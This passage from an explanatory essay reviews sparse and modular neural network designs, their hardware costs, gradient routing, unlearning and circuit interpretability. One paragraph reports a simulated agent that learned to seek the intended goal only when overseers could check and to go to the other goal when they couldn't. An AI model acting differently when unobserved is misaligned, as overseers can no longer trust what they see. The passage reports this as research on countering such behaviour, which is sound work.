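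This version solved 3.8 percentage points more of the hard Sudoku puzzles than the Tiny Recursive Model and 8.4 points more of another set of pencil puzzles. The two models did equally well on mazes. In Glass and colleagues' own runs, a simpler network with one state learned over 99% of its training puzzles but solved only 52% to 57% of new ones. They argue that a slowly changing answer acts as a bottleneck that prevents such memorisation. Limiting how fast the answer changes can therefore remain useful over many passes, even though repeated passes weaken a limit on width.

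The design also requires the answer to be in the slow values, because the output layer can read only those. But the comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the fast and slow values have different functions.

Researchers could test whether feedback serves Helm-Burger's purpose by training two linked modules on two tasks, with and without feedback. They would keep the width of the link fixed and vary the number of passes. If extra passes mainly help the modules share work, double dissociations should weaken as the number of passes grows. If feedback mainly helps each module get the few values it needs, the dissociations should be stronger with feedback than without.

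## What do specialised modules cost, and what do they make possible?

Helm-Burger's proposal depends on the new design being competitive with existing models, but a network with far fewer weights can take just as long to run.

### Why removing weights may not save time

Running a network mostly means multiplying tables of weights by lists of activities. AI developers do this on graphics processors, whose fastest circuits, called tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chip copies a block of neighbouring weights into a small, fast memory, multiplies it, and moves on to the next. This is quick because the weights in a block are stored side by side and the chip uses each number many times after fetching it.

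If training sets 99% of the weights to zero in scattered positions, a 128-by-128 block will still have about 164 nonzero weights out of 16,384. Practically no block will be all zeros, so the chip still has to fetch and multiply every block, and the network runs no faster than before.

The alternative is to process the remaining weights individually on the chip's general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores, so a scattered weight takes about 16 times as long to process as one in a dense block. The wide and narrow modules discussed earlier had a million weights each, but by this ratio the wide, sparse one would take 16 times as long to run. In theory, a sparse network would match the speed of a dense one of the same width once only 6% of its weights remained, but Gao and colleagues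 found that the general-purpose circuits were faster only when fewer than 1% remained.

Tensor cores can skip some zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Skipping them at most doubles the cores' speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got a smaller speedup.

Training is harder to speed up. Each table of weights requires three multiplications per training step: one to calculate activities, one to pass corrections back to earlier layers, and one to calculate the correction for each weight. Only the first two use the sparse table. The third multiplies two dense tables, so even if the first two took no time, training would only be about three times as fast.

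This overhead comes from scattered wiring, not from modules. Ten dense modules of 1,000 units have 10 million weights in total, while a single dense module of 10,000 units has 100 million. Each module's weights form a dense block that suits tensor cores, and a link of 100 units adds only small blocks. Dense modules joined by narrow links could therefore save time on existing chips. In a brain-like design, the overhead would come mainly from the sparse wiring inside its wide modules.

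### Modular wiring compared with random wiring

Konstantaropoulos, Smyrnakis and Papadopouli (2025), in *Neuro-inspired Ensemble-to-Ensemble Communication Primitives for Sparse and Efficient ANNs*, tested whether modular wiring performs better than equally sparse random wiring. Their network, G2GNet, is loosely based on groups of neurons that fire together in the mouse visual cortex. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, each divided into eight groups. Every unit connects to all the units in the matching group of the next layer, and to a random 15% of the units in the other seven groups. With $G$ groups, the share of possible connections that exist is

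$$\frac{p}{G} + \frac{p'(G-1)}{G}$$

where $p$ is the density between matching groups and $p'$ the density between the others. Here it is 1/8 + 0.15 × 7/8, or about 26%.

The networks classified small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small colour photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100):

| Wiring | Weights | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same width | 3,150,000 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 40.8% |
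| Dense, narrower layers | 806,400 | 90.2% | 68.4% | 38.7% |
| Random sparse | 806,100 | 89.2% | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| G2GNet | 806,100 | 91.1% | 71.5% | 42.2% |

Modular wiring beat random wiring by 1.5 to 2 percentage points on all three image datasets. It also matched or slightly beat a dense network with four times as many weights. The gain of up to 4.3% over dense networks reported in the abstract comes from comparing a narrower dense network on CIFAR-10 with a version of G2GNet that could also replace some of its connections during training. That version beat the dense network of the same width by only 1.2 points.

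Modules alone did not produce the gain. Assigning units to groups at random, regardless of which part of the picture they dealt with, reduced accuracy to about the level of random wiring. The best arrangement alternated between grouping units by picture region and mixing the regions. This fits the proof by Jarvis and colleagues, in which separating modules helped only when the division matched the structure of the data.

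G2GNet's links are also too wide to count as bottlenecks. A unit in the second or third layer receives 128 inputs from its matching group and about 134 from the other seven groups combined. Making the links between groups much sparser lowered accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy and numbers of weights, so their results don't show whether the groups specialised or how much time the design would save.

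A University of Surrey study removed far more connections. Its method, topographical sparse mapping, uses a sparse pattern modelled on the brain's wiring instead of connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The university's announcement, *Brain-inspired AI could cut energy use and boost performance*, says that this improves performance without reducing accuracy. According to PsyPost's *The secret to sustainable AI may have been in our brains*, the networks performed well on standard image datasets with up to 99% of their connections removed. But the researchers applied the brain-like mapping only to the input layer, so the study provides little evidence about modules that communicate deeper in a network.

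Technology Networks' *Brain Inspired AI Could Boost Performance While Cutting Energy Use* repeats a claim that the method uses less than 1% of the energy of a conventional system. A network with 1% of the connections needs about 1% of the multiplications, but its energy use would fall that far only on hardware that could skip the rest without using any energy.

Choosing which connections to keep also takes computing time. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (2025) builds on a brain-inspired method that adds and removes connections during training. The time the original method needs grows with the cube of the number of connections per unit, so ten times as many would take 1,000 times as long. This limited the method to extremely sparse networks. According to the paper's full title, the improved version lets sparse transformers perform as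 well as fully connected ones. If so, sparsity need not reduce performance, but this doesn't show that the network's parts have specialised.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) makes a claim closer to Helm-Burger's condition. It presents its model as a missing link between the transformer and models of the brain, and claims that the model's graph is modular and that the model performs about as well as a transformer. One team, from the company Pathway, designed the architecture, built the baseline models and ran the experiments. Developers often know better how to get good results from their own design than from a rival one, so the performance claim needs an independent test like ARC Prize's check of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Modularity is also a property of the graph's structure, and the groups in it may not do different jobs.

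### Transformers with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI accepted slow networks in exchange for ones that people could understand. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with dense tables and reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also made activity mildly sparse, with about a quarter of the values active at each stage of a layer.

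A unit with only a few connections can't contribute slightly to hundreds of computations. Spreading one concept over many units uses up connections that the network needs for other things. Both effects should make the network more likely to form separate circuits, which are sets of connected units that each perform one task.

To find the circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping its average error at 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They removed each part by replacing its activity with its average over the training text.

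The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for the task, though a small circuit can still share parts with circuits for other tasks.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit in the first layer is active for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

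Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse when the total number of weights, including zeros, stayed the same. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. This is some evidence that a larger model can offset the loss in prediction quality from sparsity, but Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

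Not all networks with specialised parts have the extreme penalty of weight-sparse transformers. The penalty is far smaller in other designs, including the mildly topographic networks of Deb and colleagues and the labelled experts of AlKhamissi and colleagues.

A slow, readable model could also help people study a fast one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, using small networks called bridges to translate between the two models' activity at each stage. They found a value in the sparse model that represented whether a quotation mark was single or double, changed the value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of predicting a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They suggest training a sparse companion on a narrow but important subject,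 such as deception, which would need much less computing than explaining everything a large model does.

### Choosing where a network learns something

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to put a capability in a chosen part of a network without changing how the network's parts are connected. The method controls which weights learn from which data. If the designer wants one group of units to handle biology, then in the chosen layers, training on biology texts changes only the weights that feed those units.

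The method works by blocking corrections. Let $x$ be a unit's activity and $m$ a number that the designer chooses for the current example:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(x)$$

Here $\text{stop}(x)$ has the same value as $x$, but the training program treats it as a constant. If $x$ is 3, $x'$ is 3 whatever $m$ is, so $m$ doesn't affect the network's answer. But when the program calculates how the error would respond to a change in $x$, it counts only the first term, which multiplies the correction by $m$. The unit learns as usual if $m$ is 1, but no correction passes back through it if $m$ is 0.

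In the simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest, and penalised large values. They then trained separate networks to reconstruct every digit from one half of the numbers. A network given the second half could reconstruct only 5 to 9. The results hardly varied across 20 runs, so this is functional localisation in the full sense.

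In a language model with 303 million weights, the researchers routed the word "California" to one entry in the list of numbers that passes between layers. Related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same entry even though the researchers had not routed them. Adding a value to that entry made the model write about California.

### Removing what the network has learned

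If a capability is localised in one region, deleting that region should remove the capability. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They added units to some layers and routed words from stories that mentioned forests or trees to these units. After training, they deleted the added units and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

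With labels for every forest story, the researchers could leave those stories out of training. With this method, data filtering, the models were the most resistant to relearning when later trained on 64 forest stories. After the researchers corrected for gradient routing's general loss of performance, it did about as well on that test as a standard method for removing knowledge after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more knowledge than any other method, including filtering. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the loss grew with the amount of data routed.

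Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when only some stories are labelled to an effect they call absorption. If the labelled forest stories have produced useful units in the chosen region, those units are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, and they help predict the next word. The remaining error is small, so it does little to make the rest of the network learn about forests.

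Absorption did not occur in a design with two separate experts, one for labelled forest stories and the other for everything else. Only the second expert processed the unlabelled forest stories, so it had to learn about forests from them. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories. Designs with very narrow links may have the same problem, because a module can absorb related work only if its output reaches the rest of the network when that work comes up.

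The researchers also tried to remove knowledge about viruses from a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 words, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those units after training. They then retrained the model on general text for 32 steps, and finally on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. The table gives the average prediction error in nats:

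| Text | Before | After deletion | After both rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts to forget | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General educational text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

At first, the deletion harmed the model's performance on general text even more than on biology. After retraining, performance on general text had almost recovered, but the error on biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion. The model therefore gave the right word a probability about 17% lower than before on biology texts, compared with 3% lower on general text. The increase in biology error was nearly as large without the 20 routed words, so the effect was not limited to them.

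This shows real but modest localisation. The region also contained much that the model needed for ordinary text, at least until the other units adjusted, just as Cook and colleagues' networks still needed their little-used experts. The virus experiment measured prediction error, which doesn't show how much dangerous advice the model could still give.

Cloud and colleagues also used gradient routing to shape the behaviour of a simulated agent, which moved around a grid containing two goals, a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted it to reach the diamond, but they could see which goal it reached in only some of the training runs, and the agent could tell in advance which squares they could check. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when they could check and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't. With gradient routing, one expert learned from observed visits to the diamond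 and the other from observed visits to the ghost. The diamond expert then went to the diamond even when nobody could check. With observations for only 5% of the goals, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many observations.

These results set a demanding standard for brain-like wiring, because gradient routing puts a chosen capability in a known place and works in fairly ordinary networks. But gradient routing needs examples of that capability, and its results depend heavily on which data the designer routes, where, and how strongly. Brain-like wiring would be more valuable if it also localised functions that nobody had thought to label. A designer could combine the two methods by using a few labelled examples to assign a function to one of several interchangeable modules, then relying on the wiring to keep related computation there.

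### From a known place to an explanation

Cloud and colleagues argue that people don't need to understand a whole network if they can control the parts that matter for safety. This seems right for deletion, since the researchers removed some knowledge of viruses by deleting 640 units, without working out how those units represent a virus.

Monitoring a model requires knowing what a region computes about a subject, as well as where the model processes that subject. Suppose a region becomes active whenever a user asks about viruses. It might respond equally strongly to a question about designing a vaccine and one about designing a weapon, so knowing that the region is active would not be enough to tell them apart.

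One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues studied shows how much more we can learn by explaining how a circuit works than by only locating it. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The researchers found a value that represents how deeply the list is nested. Someone who knew only this might label the value "nesting depth" and expect it to work on any list.

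The researchers also worked out how the model calculates the value. One attention component averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model treats the nested list as flat. A flat list with one open bracket among 20 tokens also gives 0.05. Two stray open brackets in a comment before it would raise the average to 3/22, or about 0.14, and the model would close one bracket too many.

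Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the full model made them. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The label "nesting depth" was misleading for all but short lists. Any label that researchers give a module using one set of tasks could be similarly misleading on other tasks.

Parts of a circuit can also have other jobs. Only some of the circuit units that the researchers checked kept exactly the same meaning across the full range of training code. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

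A stricter test would set each irrelevant part to any value it takes on normal text and require the answer to stay the same. Replacing the part with its average is an easier test, because the average removes variation that might interfere with the circuit. The researchers also say two values that supposedly mean the same thing should be interchangeable. Their circuits did not consistently meet these standards.

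Explaining a circuit takes time too. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day to explain. A perfectly specialised module of 1,000 densely connected units would still contain a million weights. Researchers would know where to start, but the dense wiring inside the module could leave them with much the same problem as in an ordinary network.

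Sparse wiring inside modules might therefore justify some of the extra computation it requires. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers could be explained individually, unlike the weights of a dense model. In a dense model, a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that fits it on one kind of text may fail on another.
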